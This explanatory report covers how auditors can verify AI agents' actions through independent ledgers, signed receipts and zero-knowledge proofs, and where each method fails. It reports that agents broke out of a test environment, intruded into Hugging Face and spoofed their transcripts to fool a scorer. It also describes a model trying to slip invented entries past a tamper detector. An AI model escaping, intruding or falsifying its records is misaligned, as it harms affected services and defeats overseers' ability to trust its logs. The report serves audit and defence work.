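The most convincing test used 84 new runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, from a vendor whose models were not used in the earlier runs. The researchers fixed all rules and exemptions before the first run. The program found 64 of 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing items in 15 of them, but the SWE-agent harness had in fact dropped those replies. By the arithmetic for clean samples, no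 false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.5 per cent.

Fixing the rules beforehand mattered. In an earlier test, the program found 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. These false alarms fell to 1 only after the researchers read the records and added exemptions.

A model that could see the rules also tried to get an invented item past the program, in two rounds of 50 attempts. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text, but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. In a payment log, the equivalent would be entering a real payment twice. A stricter version of the program, which lets each ledger item account for only one item in the record, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one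 harness.

In the hardest case, the harness falsified both its own record and the model's input. It changed the output of a failed software test to a pass before sending it to the model, so the false result also entered the ledger of model traffic. The monitor had stored the test process's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

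The ledger still has weaknesses. The last tool output of a run never returns to the model, so a harness can rewrite it, and the monitor can check the new text only against the exit code. The program also does not check the prompts that the harness writes. The ledger's operator could also rewrite the ledger itself. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs and found them byte-for-byte identical to the ledger. Without such copies, the customer has to trust the operator.

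The study covered one operator and programming tasks of at most seven minutes. For the broker, such a ledger would show that the model requested a payment of 4,200 euros and that a program contacted the bank, but not how much the bank paid out. The auditor would still need the bank's list for that.

### Where a second writer can come from

One common choice is a gateway, a component that every action of a certain kind has to pass through. Zhao's example is a mail gateway run by the firm's IT department, which counts as independent because the agent's team does not control it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) assumes an adversary who controls everything the operator runs, including proxies and monitoring, so the gateway would not count as independent under that assumption. Which view is right depends on whom the auditor suspects. The broker's internal auditor can use the IT department's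 records to check the agent's team. A regulator who suspects the whole broker needs a record from outside it, such as the bank's list.

A gateway misses any action that bypasses it. It may also fail to show who acted, such as when a person and an agent share an account. Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each request and check the grant before allowing the action.

Figuera proposes that the service at the other end of each call write the record. In this system, called Sello, a payment would work as follows:

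1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains the public encryption key of its owner, the person or company it acts for. The issuer has signed the token, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The bank carries out or refuses the payment, and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome, and digests of the request and the reply.
3. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the bank's own key, and sends it to a public log that accepts only additions.
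4. The owner later searches the log for receipts that carry the digest of the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

A compromised agent cannot forge these receipts without the bank's key. On Figuera's laptop, creating a receipt took 0.45 milliseconds and verifying one took 0.28. The owner could check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of computing time, not counting network time.

The largest gap is adoption. Figuera puts it at zero in 2026 and admits that services have little reason to start issuing such receipts. An agent that avoided participating services would leave no receipts, so its owner could not tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. A service could also collude with the operator.

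A search can also miss receipts that exist. The operator of the public log might return ten receipts when there are twenty, and each of the ten would verify. The owner can guard against this by downloading the whole log, having services send receipts to several logs, or using a log whose operator signs a statement that the answer is complete. If the broker owns the agent, the auditor needs the broker's tokens to find the receipts and its key to read them, so she will not find payments made with a token that the broker conceals.

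*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes receipts that are easier to introduce because the agent's own runtime writes them. The runtime executes each tool call and creates a receipt using a secret key that the language model cannot access. It then compares the model's answer with the receipts. If the model reports five emails and the receipt lists three, the user gets a warning. In a benchmark of 1,800 artificial answers in four languages, the system found 91 per cent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of the clean answers, taking less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

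Basu calls these receipts complete because the runtime issues exactly one for every tool call. This helps a user who trusts the runtime but not the model. An auditor who doubts the operator gains little, because the runtime is part of the harness. It can execute a payment without writing a receipt, or write a receipt for a payment that never happened. The receipts also prove nothing to an outsider, because checking one requires a shared secret key that could also be used to forge one. Nor do they cover the intermediate steps of agents that call their own tools outside the runtime. For these agents, Basu relies instead on checks such as fetching the web pages they cite.

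### Who held the records of the Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no single organisation had a full record of what they did. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to OpenAI's incident report, an alert about its own systems on 19 July led its staff to an account at an outside storage service where the agents had kept files, including Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that its own investigation had also found the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies identified the attacker by comparing records they had kept separately.

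OpenAI held most of the evidence about the agents themselves. It gave investigators from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board where the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes several gaps in this material. Some communication took place elsewhere, and when the agents' working environments reset, the transcripts lost their most recent entries.

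The agents had also tampered with the transcripts. They believed that an automated scorer would read them, so they developed a way to run one command while the transcript recorded another. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. Zhao's model excludes this case because it assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take. METR noticed only small tests, but it could not rule out more elaborate tampering that its search had missed.

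METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, using data that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. Their access was unusually broad, but they had no independent list to check whether the transcripts were complete. Hugging Face's evidence had gaps too. Kuan told Help Net Security that the company said it could retrieve only some of the agents' logs.

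The surviving records clearly show that the agents left their test environment, but it is harder to show that something did not happen. For example, the agents planted a manipulated software image in OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any other task ran it. How reassuring this is depends on whether OpenAI's records covered every task that could have run the image.

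## When does a valid proof describe something other than the real run?

Even if a proof system accepts only true statements, an auditor can reach a false conclusion when the statement concerns a different model, amount, payment or run from the one she has in mind. She has to find out what ties each value in the statement to the payment that left the bank, which she cannot learn by verifying the proof again.

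### The model on file and the model in service

The deployment gap is the difference between the model a proof is about and the model that serves customers. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, which presents a system they built to produce proofs for auditors. In their example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model without revealing it. The bank computes a digest of the model's equations, weights and lookup tables, and every proof includes that digest. If the bank changes a single weight, the digest changes and the earlier proofs no longer match. But the bank could keep proving things about the approved model while its live server runs another one. The example also uses inputs from a test set that the regulator has validated, so the proofs do not cover real applicants' scores.

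The broker could also prove one model's scores while running another. Suppose a small model gives each invoice a fraud score, and the payment gate stops any invoice that scores above 0.7. The broker registers a strict model and proves its scores for 200 test invoices. All 200 proofs verify, but the live server runs a laxer model because the strict one held up too many payments.

Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest three remedies. The broker can run the live service in a TEE, whose attestation identifies the model it loaded. It can keep a signed public log of the models its server loads, although the broker may leave the laxer model out of a log it writes itself. Or it can record every input and output of the live server in a hash chain tied to the approved model's digest.

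With the hash chain, the auditor can pick a payment from the bank's list and ask for a proof that the approved model gives the recorded score. If the laxer model scored an invoice at 0.4 and the approved model would have scored it at 0.9, the broker cannot produce a valid proof for 0.4. If the broker records 0.9 instead, the chain shows that the broker paid an invoice the gate should have stopped.

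For small models, the broker could also have the gate refuse any payment that arrives without a proof. On a desktop computer, Scaramuzza and colleagues needed 0.74 seconds to prove one output of a credit model with 7,800 parameters, about 110,000 times longer than the 6.7 microseconds needed to compute the output alone. Even so, proofs for all 100,000 payments would take only about 20.5 hours a month. Proving the output of a large language model takes far more computation, so the auditor would probably have to rely on attestation or on checking selected entries in the chain.

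### A rule proved about the wrong number

The source gap is the possible difference between the number in a proof and the number in the system of record, the database that an organisation treats as authoritative. Suppose the broker caps payments to new payees at 10,000 euros, and a new supplier sends an invoice for 42,000. A hijacked agent makes up a figure of 4,200 euros, commits to it, and correctly proves that the committed amount is within the cap.

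Gopalakrishna, whose gateway checks such proofs in about a millisecond, considers this gap a more serious limit on cryptographic policy enforcement than the computation needed to generate proofs. The preferred remedy is to run the proving software next to the database, so that the agent never handles the amount, and to have the database sign the commitment. Alternatively, the database can give the agent the amount with a signature that ties it to the commitment, which requires fewer changes to the database but lets the agent see the amount.

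Payments also allow a simpler check, since the bank has to learn the amount anyway. The broker can send the bank the random number that opens the commitment, and the bank can reject an instruction for any other amount.

Neither the proof nor a signature tells a distant verifier which program read the database. Gopalakrishna therefore combines the proof with a hardware attestation and binds each to the other:

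1. The gateway issues a nonce, a fresh number for this request only.
2. A program in a TEE reads the amount from the database and commits to it.
3. The platform signs an attestation. It contains the program's measurement and a digest of the commitment, the rule and its version, the nonce and the order's reference.
4. The program makes the proof. The hash that supplies the proof's random challenges also covers the attestation.
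5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, measurement and nonce, recomputes the digest, and verifies the proof.

Step 3 ties the attestation to the commitment, so nobody can attach a genuine attestation from a 4,200-euro payment to another amount. Step 4 ties the proof to the attestation, so nobody can pair the proof with an attestation from a different program. The proof and the attestation must also use the same nonce, or an attacker could combine a fresh attestation with an old proof. The team that signs the payment cap also signs the measurement of the only program allowed to make the proof.

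Gopalakrishna has tested this design only against a mock attestation authority whose root key comes from a public seed, so anyone could forge its signatures. The tests show that the software accepts matching pairs and rejects mismatched ones, but they provide no evidence of security against someone who controls the machine. Real hardware would also add overhead that Gopalakrishna has not measured. The attestation would take up several kilobytes, far more than the proof, and every new build of the proving program would need a newly signed measurement.

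Partial adoption can also break the system. In an early version, the program always attested, but the gateway expected an attestation only if somebody had registered a measurement. Without a registered measurement, every honest proof failed. The unit tests missed this, and Gopalakrishna found it only when running the whole system end to end.

Even with real hardware, the attestation would show which program made the commitment, not what data it received. A program in one of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves has no network connection of its own and reaches the database through the host machine, which belongs to the party under suspicion. To prevent tampering on the way, the program has to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. The measured code must also include a way to recognise the genuine database, or the host could direct the program to a fake one. With both protections, the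 host could still delay or block the data but could not change it. Gopalakrishna specifies this arrangement but has not measured it. It would not help if somebody had entered the wrong amount in the database.

### One proof for two payments

The context gap occurs when someone uses a genuine proof for a request, time or action other than the one it was made for. For example, a proof that "the committed amount is at most 10,000 euros" is not tied to a particular payment. If the amount stays hidden, someone could attach the proof made for Keller Ltd's 4,200 euros to an order for 42,000.

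In *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs*, Ootani (2026) studied this problem in a location service whose users unlock digital items by proving that they are near a spot without revealing exactly where they are. If two items share a spot and radius, a proof made for one also satisfies the equations for the other. In simulations based on busy urban places, Ootani found 110 to 506 pairs of items per minute where a proof for one could be used for the other.

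The remedy depends on where the system puts the details of the request.

| Details of the request | Old proof sent with a new request | Proof moved to another item that shares the same nonce |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce checked beside the proof | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nonce inside the proved statement | Rejected | Accepted |
| Nonce, item and rule version inside the statement | Rejected | Rejected |

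Checking the nonce separately from the proof fails because the attacker can usually get a valid nonce for the second item by asking for one, and nothing in the old proof contradicts the new nonce. Ootani points out that the same argument applies to any proof about a property of a lasting object, such as an access token or credential.

A server can block these transfers with the nonce but not the item in the statement, provided it issues a different nonce for every request and records which item each nonce belongs to. Ootani counted six ways this can fail, compared with one when the statement also includes the item. Adding the item did not measurably change proving time.

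Gopalakrishna's order-limit proofs already cover all three, and the broker's proofs should do the same. In a live test between a trading agent and an execution server, the server rejected orders that had no proof or carried a proof for another order. Including the rule version also means that if the broker removes a payee from its approved list and publishes the list as a new version, last month's proofs for that payee stop working.

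The broker's system still has to assign order references correctly. If it gives two payments the same reference, a proof for one is also a proof for the other.

### Running the model again afterwards

The replay gap arises when a provider answers with one version of a model and later proves a run of another. Because proof systems need a whole-number copy of the model, a provider may serve customers with the fast floating-point original and run the copy only when an auditor asks for a proof. Lim and Yong state that such a proof is not evidence that the earlier floating-point run took place.

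Suppose that in March the broker's agent misread an invoice and instructed the bank to pay 42,000 euros instead of 4,200. In April the broker runs the copy on the same prompt, and the copy writes 4,200. The proof of the April run is valid, but if the auditor mistakes it for a proof of the March run, she will conclude that the model made no mistake. The bank's list would show her the 42,000 euro payment, but if no other party had recorded the action, she might have nothing to compare the proof with.

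Lim and Yong measured how closely such a copy matches its original, using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. They ran both versions on the same Wikipedia passages and compared each version's most likely next token at 334,705 positions. The tokens matched at 84.8 or 84.9 per cent of positions, depending on the data used to set the copy's number ranges. This is close to the 86.3 per cent that Solberg found for a much larger model.

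The copy was nearly as good as the original at predicting the actual next token, getting it right 49.2 per cent of the time compared with 50.5 per cent. A copy can therefore do well on a benchmark and still write different answers, because small differences accumulate. When both versions continued 16 short prompts by eight tokens, all eight tokens matched for only five prompts. If each token had matched independently with 85 per cent probability, about four prompts would have matched. Payment instructions are more predictable than encyclopaedia text, so they would probably match more often, but Lim and Yong did not test any. They also produced a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model without measuring how faithful that copy was.

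An early version of the TinyLlama copy rounded some internal values too coarsely and wrote nonsense. Given the same text, it chose the same next token as the original only 16 per cent of the time, compared with about 90 per cent after the repair. A proof system would have worked just as well on the broken copy, because soundness concerns whether the computation followed the registered equations, not whether those equations match the original model. An auditor therefore needs a separate report on how closely the copy matches the original, ideally one she can reproduce.

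Small numerical errors can also matter for simpler models. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite relative errors of up to one part in a thousand from converting a model for proving. An invoice that scored 0.7003 in the original model could score 0.6996 in the converted one, putting it on the other side of the broker's threshold. They recommend checking that the error is too small to matter under the relevant regulation and, if it isn't, using more precise numbers or proving a bound on the error.

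The most direct remedy is to serve customers the copy itself, but the provider should also save each run and commit to it immediately. When Lim and Yong reran their fixed copy on a GPU with the same input, 4 of 20 repeats gave a different answer from the first run. They attribute this to the varying order of the copy's remaining floating-point operations. A different answer from a later run therefore does not prove that the provider cheated.

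An auditor might instead accept a replay that is close enough to the original. Lim and Yong don't specify how close, but they say a threshold would need testing on dishonest runs as well as honest ones. Researchers studying records of model training have already seen what can happen when a verifier allows a margin of error.

### Training records that passed inspection

Training a model means adjusting its weights in many small steps. In each step, software measures the model's error on a batch of data and moves the weights in a direction that reduces it, with the learning rate determining how far they move. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a record to show that somebody had done this work. It was meant to help settle disputes over who trained a model and to check the work of outside contractors.

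The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, together with the settings, signatures of the data and a list of the batches used. A verifier starts from one set of saved weights, repeats the next few training steps, and compares the result with the next saved set. Hardware noise usually prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts any difference below a threshold. Jia and colleagues used theory and experiments to argue that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model.

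Zhang and colleagues soon contradicted this in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) by describing forgeries that take less computation. But Fang, Jia and colleagues reported in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that they could reproduce only part of that result. One of the attacks never worked for either team. Another required the forger to choose settings that the verifier should control, and it failed when the verifier compared the weights more often and used a stricter threshold.

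Fang and colleagues then found a simpler attack that does not need control of those settings. For example, suppose a stolen model has a single weight, 5.0, and the verifier accepts differences of up to 0.01. The forger writes down 1,001 saved values, from 0 to 5.0 in increments of 0.005, and declares a learning rate so small that training barely moves the weight. When the verifier repeats the step from 0.005, she gets almost exactly 0.005 again. The recorded value is 0.010, but the difference is within her threshold, so she accepts the step. All 1,000 steps pass in the same way, although no training took place.

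On two image-recognition models, forged training records passed even though the verifier checked every update. The records could list random data, and forging each update took less computation than running the model once on an input. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because the forger can take smaller steps, while hardware noise would cause honest trainers to start failing.

To save work, Jia and colleagues had suggested checking only the largest updates, because they expected forged records to contain suspicious jumps. Fang and colleagues showed that a forger can exploit this rule by making the largest updates genuine and keeping the invalid ones smaller. An audit that examines only payments above a known amount has the same weakness. Selecting updates at random would prevent the forger from controlling which ones are checked, but it would not stop the attack with tiny steps,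 since every one of those steps passes the check.

A better test compares the difference with the size of the update. In the example, the recorded step is 0.005 and the repeated one is almost zero, so the difference is far larger than the smaller step, and the verifier rejects the recorded step. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not show that it would stop every attack. Nobody knows whether having the finished weights reduces the computation needed to construct a valid path to them. Fang and colleagues concluded that a provably robust check would require a better theory of how training works.

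*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) later classified forgeries by direction. A forger can invent data and a training method and then run them forwards, or can invent the series of weights first, as in the attack with tiny steps, and then find data and a method that seem to explain it.

Forged records also affect claims of unlearning, meaning that a company has removed someone's data from a model. Suppose a former client asks the broker to remove her invoices from the fraud model. Retraining would be expensive, so the broker keeps the same weights and constructs a second training record that omits her invoices. If both records pass verification, the model appears to have been trained both with and without them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes this contradiction as effectively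 deleting the examples from the training set. The client would receive a valid record even though the model had not changed.

### Recording training while it happens

Fang and colleagues considered commitments promising, particularly commitments to the data. A trainer that has to publish digests as training proceeds cannot start from the finished weights and work backwards.

Proving every update mathematically would remove the margin of error as well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes doing this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and also proving that each batch came from the declared data. It limits the computation needed by training only a small part of the model's parameters. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) consider such proofs too slow for full training. They cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with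 10 million parameters.

Their alternative records a compact fingerprint of the weights after every update and links the fingerprints in a signed hash chain. Software on the trainer's machine repeats randomly chosen updates during training. It stores the update procedure in a form that allows exact repetition, which should remove the tolerance that the tiny steps relied on. If it repeated 1 in 100 updates, it would miss a single false update 99 per cent of the time, but it would miss all of 300 false updates only about 5 per cent of the time.

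In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. A verifier can also ask whether the trainer used a particular example. The former client would want to check a claim that the trainer left an example out, and for that she needs access to the training data as well as the finished model.

The formal security argument assumes that a cryptographic proof verifies the recording software. The fast version replaces this proof with an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the chain. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can neither imitate this program nor extract or alter its code without invalidating the record. A trainer who managed to imitate it could sign a complete record of training that never took place.

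## How can a false statement pass verification?

The proofs in the previous section were valid, but they described the wrong model, amount or run. A verifier can also accept a false statement when one of her assumptions about the proof system is wrong. Most often, this is the assumption that the system's equations rule out every wrong answer.

### A missing range check

Suppose the broker requires a second approval for payments of 10,000 euros or more. Its circuit, the set of equations that encodes the rule, works out how many whole thousands, q, an amount a contains. It needs two lines:

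a = 1,000 × q + r

0 ≤ r ≤ 999

For 42,000 euros, only q = 42 and r = 0 satisfy both lines, so the payment needs a second approval. If the developer forgets the second line, q = 4 and r = 38,000 also satisfy the first line. The broker can then prove the payment contains only four whole thousands. The cryptography works as designed, but the auditor wrongly assumed the equations had only one solution.

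Honest test runs don't reveal the mistake, because the broker's software still divides 42,000 by 1,000 and gets 42. For the same reason, an honest broker could use the faulty circuit for years without producing a false proof. To find the mistake, a tester has to put false values into the witness and check whether the equations still hold.

A missing equation went unnoticed for four years in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses proofs to keep payments private. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), two parts of the circuit for Zcash's Orchard pool should have used the same value, but no equation forced them to match. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026) locates the fault in a shared circuit library and rates it 9.3 out of 10 for severity. Taylor Hornby found the fault on 29 May 2026, and developers fixed it within days. zkSecurity (2026) then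 spent a week looking for similar faults.

In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write that someone could have created unlimited counterfeit coins without detection. Because Orchard hides its payments, nobody can establish cryptographically whether this happened. The broker's auditor would have a similar problem with proofs made before the circuit was repaired. The broker could prove the same payments again with the corrected circuit if it had kept the witnesses, but if it had deleted them for confidentiality, the auditor could no longer rely on the old proofs.

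### How common the bugs are

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey of such bugs. It covers 141 vulnerabilities that auditors, researchers and developers reported between 2018 and 2024.

| Where the bug was | Number | Could let a false statement pass |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 99 | 94 |
| Proof system | 23 | 17 |
| Application around the proof | 13 | 11 |
| Compiler and related tools | 6 | 2 |

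Of the 99 circuit bugs, 95 were missing or weak constraints. The most common cause was a mistake in translating ordinary program logic into equations (34 cases). In another 25 cases, the circuit did not check its inputs. The survey counts only published bugs, so it cannot show what share of circuits are faulty. Many of the reports did not include a working exploit, and Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no malicious attack at the time. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) cites a later attack that drained about $2.1 million from a service called Aztec Connect.

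Even if a developer writes every necessary constraint, the compiler can drop one when it translates the circuit. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 13 bugs, seven of them affecting soundness, in four sets of circuit tools. One compiler, Corset, omitted constraints that came after a return statement and wrongly discarded some complex ones. The tools' developers fixed every soundness bug except the one that discards complex constraints. An auditor who reads only the circuit's source code would miss such bugs.

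Automated tools find some of the mistakes. Kolozyan and colleagues tested six tools on 70 real bugs in Circom, a widely used circuit language. When the researchers isolated the faulty code, the tools together found 32 of the 70. In complete projects, which is what an auditor would receive, they found 11 of 56. They found none of the six bugs that came from a mistake in the circuit's design, probably because a tool cannot determine what the designer intended. The study did not measure false alarms.

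### Virtual machines that prove ordinary programs

Developers can avoid writing circuits by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM. They write the rule in an ordinary programming language, and the zkVM proves that a processor executed the program correctly. The zkVM's circuit encodes the processor's instructions, so the same circuit works for every program. The broker could write its payment check in about a page of code and leave the equations to the zkVM's developers.

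These circuits are large and have had the same kind of bug. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) reports eleven bugs in mature, regularly audited systems. Three were soundness bugs, and eight stopped honest users from proving true statements. The makers of one system, RISC Zero, paid a $50,000 reward for one of the soundness bugs.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) describes a missing range check in OpenVM that closely resembles the toy circuit. One type of instruction contains a 12-bit number, which can be at most 4,095. OpenVM splits it into two pieces and rebuilds it as the first piece plus 256 times the second. For 4,095, the pieces are 255 and 15. OpenVM did not check that the second piece was below 16, and it used the rebuilt number without comparing it with the one in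 the instruction. A prover could therefore enter 31 instead of 15 as the second piece, which gives 8,191, and prove the result of a different calculation from the one in the program.

Wen and colleagues built BEAK, a testing tool that searches for such gaps. They listed 60 conditions that any correct zkVM of this type must enforce, such as keeping each piece of a number within its proper range. BEAK generates programs that reach the unusual cases where a condition matters, then alters the witness near the step where this happens and checks whether it still satisfies the equations. If it does, the researchers produce a complete proof from the altered witness, and they count a soundness bug only if the zkVM's own verifier accepts that proof.

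They ran BEAK on six leading zkVMs for five days each, using 37 known bugs as a benchmark.

| | Known bugs | BEAK found |
|---|---|---|
| Equations accept a false witness | 28 | 16 |
| Machine computes a wrong result or crashes | 9 | 9 |

The tool from *Arguzz* found five of the 37 bugs with the same computing time. A version of BEAK without the list of conditions found the nine wrong results and crashes but none of the 28 weak equations, even though it altered witness values at random. The full version found all 11 known bugs in OpenVM but only two of nine in SP1. The 12 bugs it missed across all systems either required changing several values together or were in parts specific to one system. A zkVM can therefore still have bugs when BEAK finds none.

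BEAK also found 14 new bugs in four of the six systems, and the developers confirmed and patched all of them. Some only caused crashes, while others would have allowed a prover to forge the result of a program. Three of the 14 concerned the basic rule that a register called x0 must always contain zero, which separate teams had broken in different ways. Wen and colleagues did not build attacks on deployed systems, so the study shows forgery was possible but not that anyone had done it.

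### A circuit designed around its own challenges

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of the prover's messages. It is secure if the hash function behaves like a random function, but a real hash function is a fixed program that anyone can run. Cryptographers had long known that this difference could let a protocol accept proofs of false statements, though their examples were protocols designed to fail.

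*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) demonstrates the problem in a standard protocol based on GKR, a method that checks a circuit layer by layer with the sumcheck protocol. For any hash function, the paper shows how to construct a circuit and a false statement about its output, along with a proof of that statement that the verifier accepts.

Here the verifier wrongly assumes that the circuit is independent of the challenges. If a circuit can compute the hash function, its designer can fit the circuit to the challenges that the function will produce. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because a bad circuit exists for the new one too. But the result does not mean that every circuit is unsafe, and it does not break the hash functions themselves.

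A stronger version of the result matters more for audits. For any circuit and any desired output, the researchers can construct a second circuit that computes the same function but for which they can prove the desired output, whether or not it is true. If the broker replaced its payment check with such a circuit, the auditor would see no difference between the two versions however many test payments she ran, so she would have to examine how the circuit was built.

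The attacker has to choose the circuit or influence its design. Systems that combine GKR with Fiat–Shamir and accept circuits from the prover are therefore at risk. Khovratovich and colleagues did not extend the attack to other families of proof systems. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the situations the attack requires "highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks. That seems right where a neutral party writes the circuit, since nobody would produce such a circuit by accident, but an audited firm that writes its own circuit could design one on purpose.

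One defence is to allow only circuits too shallow to compute the hash function. Another is for the auditor to choose the circuit herself. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, propose adding a new kind of computational puzzle to the transform. They prove that their version is secure in an idealised model where the known type of attack still works against the ordinary transform. This is good evidence that their version resists that type of attack, but a different type might still succeed.

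### A secret left over from the setup

Some proof systems need a setup that produces a structured reference string, a list of public values derived from a secret number s. These values let people carry out certain calculations with s without learning it.

Suppose the broker has committed to the line f(x) = 2 + 2x, whose height at x = 1 is 4, for a payment of 4,000 euros. To prove this height, it has to supply a q that satisfies

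f(s) − 4 = (s − 1) × q.

For the true height, q = 2 works for every possible s. Suppose the broker wants to claim a height of 9 instead, and s is 6. Since f(6) = 14, the broker needs a q that satisfies 14 − 9 = 5 × q, so it can use q = 1. That q satisfies the false equation only when s is 6. If the broker knows s, it can work out a q for any height this way, but otherwise it would have to guess s from an enormous number of possibilities.

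Chaliasos and colleagues explain that anyone who knows the secret from the setup, called the trapdoor, can forge proofs, so whoever runs the setup has to destroy it. If the broker ran the setup alone, the auditor has only the broker's word that the trapdoor was destroyed.

In a public ceremony, many people take turns multiplying a secret number of their own into s. If one person contributes 2 and another 3, s is 6, but neither can work this out without the other's number. A forger would need every contribution, so the setup is safe if even one participant destroys theirs. An auditor who takes part herself doesn't have to trust any of the others, as long as she checks that the final values include her contribution.

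Groth16, a popular system with very short proofs, needs a new setup for each circuit, so the broker would need a ceremony for every new version of its payment rule. Other systems can use one setup for many circuits. Systems built from Merkle trees and error-correcting codes have no trapdoor, but their proofs are larger and take longer to verify. Some projects shrink such a proof by wrapping it in a Groth16 proof, which reintroduces a trapdoor.

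### When the audited firm supplies everything

In an audit, the broker may write the payment check, compile the circuit, run the setup and produce the proofs. Chaliasos and colleagues point out that a dishonest prover can easily exploit soundness bugs because it controls the whole witness. Some blockchain services reduce this risk by accepting proofs only from authorised provers. This does not help an auditor, because the authorised prover is the broker she is auditing.

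Even so, a dishonest broker could usually cheat more easily by leaving a payment out of the log or feeding the circuit a false amount, neither of which takes cryptographic skill. Forged proofs become a more serious concern once the auditor has ruled out those methods, for example by using the bank's list. The risk is greatest if the broker also wrote the circuit, because it could leave out a range check on purpose and later call it an oversight. Judging by the results on complete projects, automated tools would probably not detect the omission.

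The auditor can take most of these choices away from the broker. She can select a widely used proof system, compile the circuit from source code she has reviewed, and insist on a setup the broker did not control. With a zkVM, she would have to review only the short payment check, which is much easier than reviewing equations, but she would depend on the zkVM's developers to have written the equations correctly.

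### Fixing each bug once

Supporters of computation proofs can fairly reply that somebody has to find and fix each of these bugs only once. Kolozyan and colleagues note that verifying one zkVM can secure a whole ecosystem of applications. Human review doesn't improve in this way, because a reviewer who misses half the violations this month will probably miss half next month too.

But a bug in shared software can harm everyone who uses it until somebody finds it. zkVMs may have several releases a year, and each can introduce new mistakes. Some of the code that researchers have verified is no longer used. The broker's own payment rule benefits least from sharing, because no other user is looking for mistakes in it.

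Machine-checked proofs, in which a program called a proof assistant checks every step of a mathematical argument, could rule out whole classes of bugs in advance. According to Kolozyan and colleagues, nobody has verified a complete zkVM this way.

| Part of a zkVM | What researchers have verified |
|---|---|
| Equations for individual instructions | The soundness of these equations in several zkVMs |
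| Special circuits for costly operations such as hashing | A few circuits, some of them only in part |
| Arguments that tie the circuit's parts together | Almost nothing |
| Underlying proof system | Some building blocks, without a link to the software in use |
| Verifier | One verifier's match to a specification that nobody has proved sound |

The proofs for OpenVM's instructions assume that the argument connecting OpenVM's parts is sound. Verification has still been useful. The engineering firm Nethermind found a critical bug while verifying a hashing circuit from the company Scroll.

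*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) bounds the chance that a GKR verifier accepts an invalid change to a Merkle tree. For a circuit with 20 layers of about a million values each, the bound is below 2⁻¹¹². Kim adds that if the circuit lacks a necessary check, the protocol always proves a weaker statement than intended. The bound is therefore of little use without a separate proof that the circuit contains every necessary check, which Kim provides for this type of circuit.

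AI systems drafted much of Kim's work, including the proofs on paper. The proof assistant checked the core of the argument, but several later steps exist only on paper, so readers have to check those themselves. The limit also applies only when a live verifier picks random challenges, so it does not cover the Fiat–Shamir step that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. Kim cites another project, Longfellow, that has machine-checked a model of a verifier without live challenges, but its main proof assumes the circuit can be trusted.

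A proof assistant will also accept a correct proof of a badly stated theorem. If a zkVM's developers tell the auditor that their system is "formally verified", she should ask which version and which parts the proof covers, and what it assumes about the rest.

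## What is gained by sampling and proving together?

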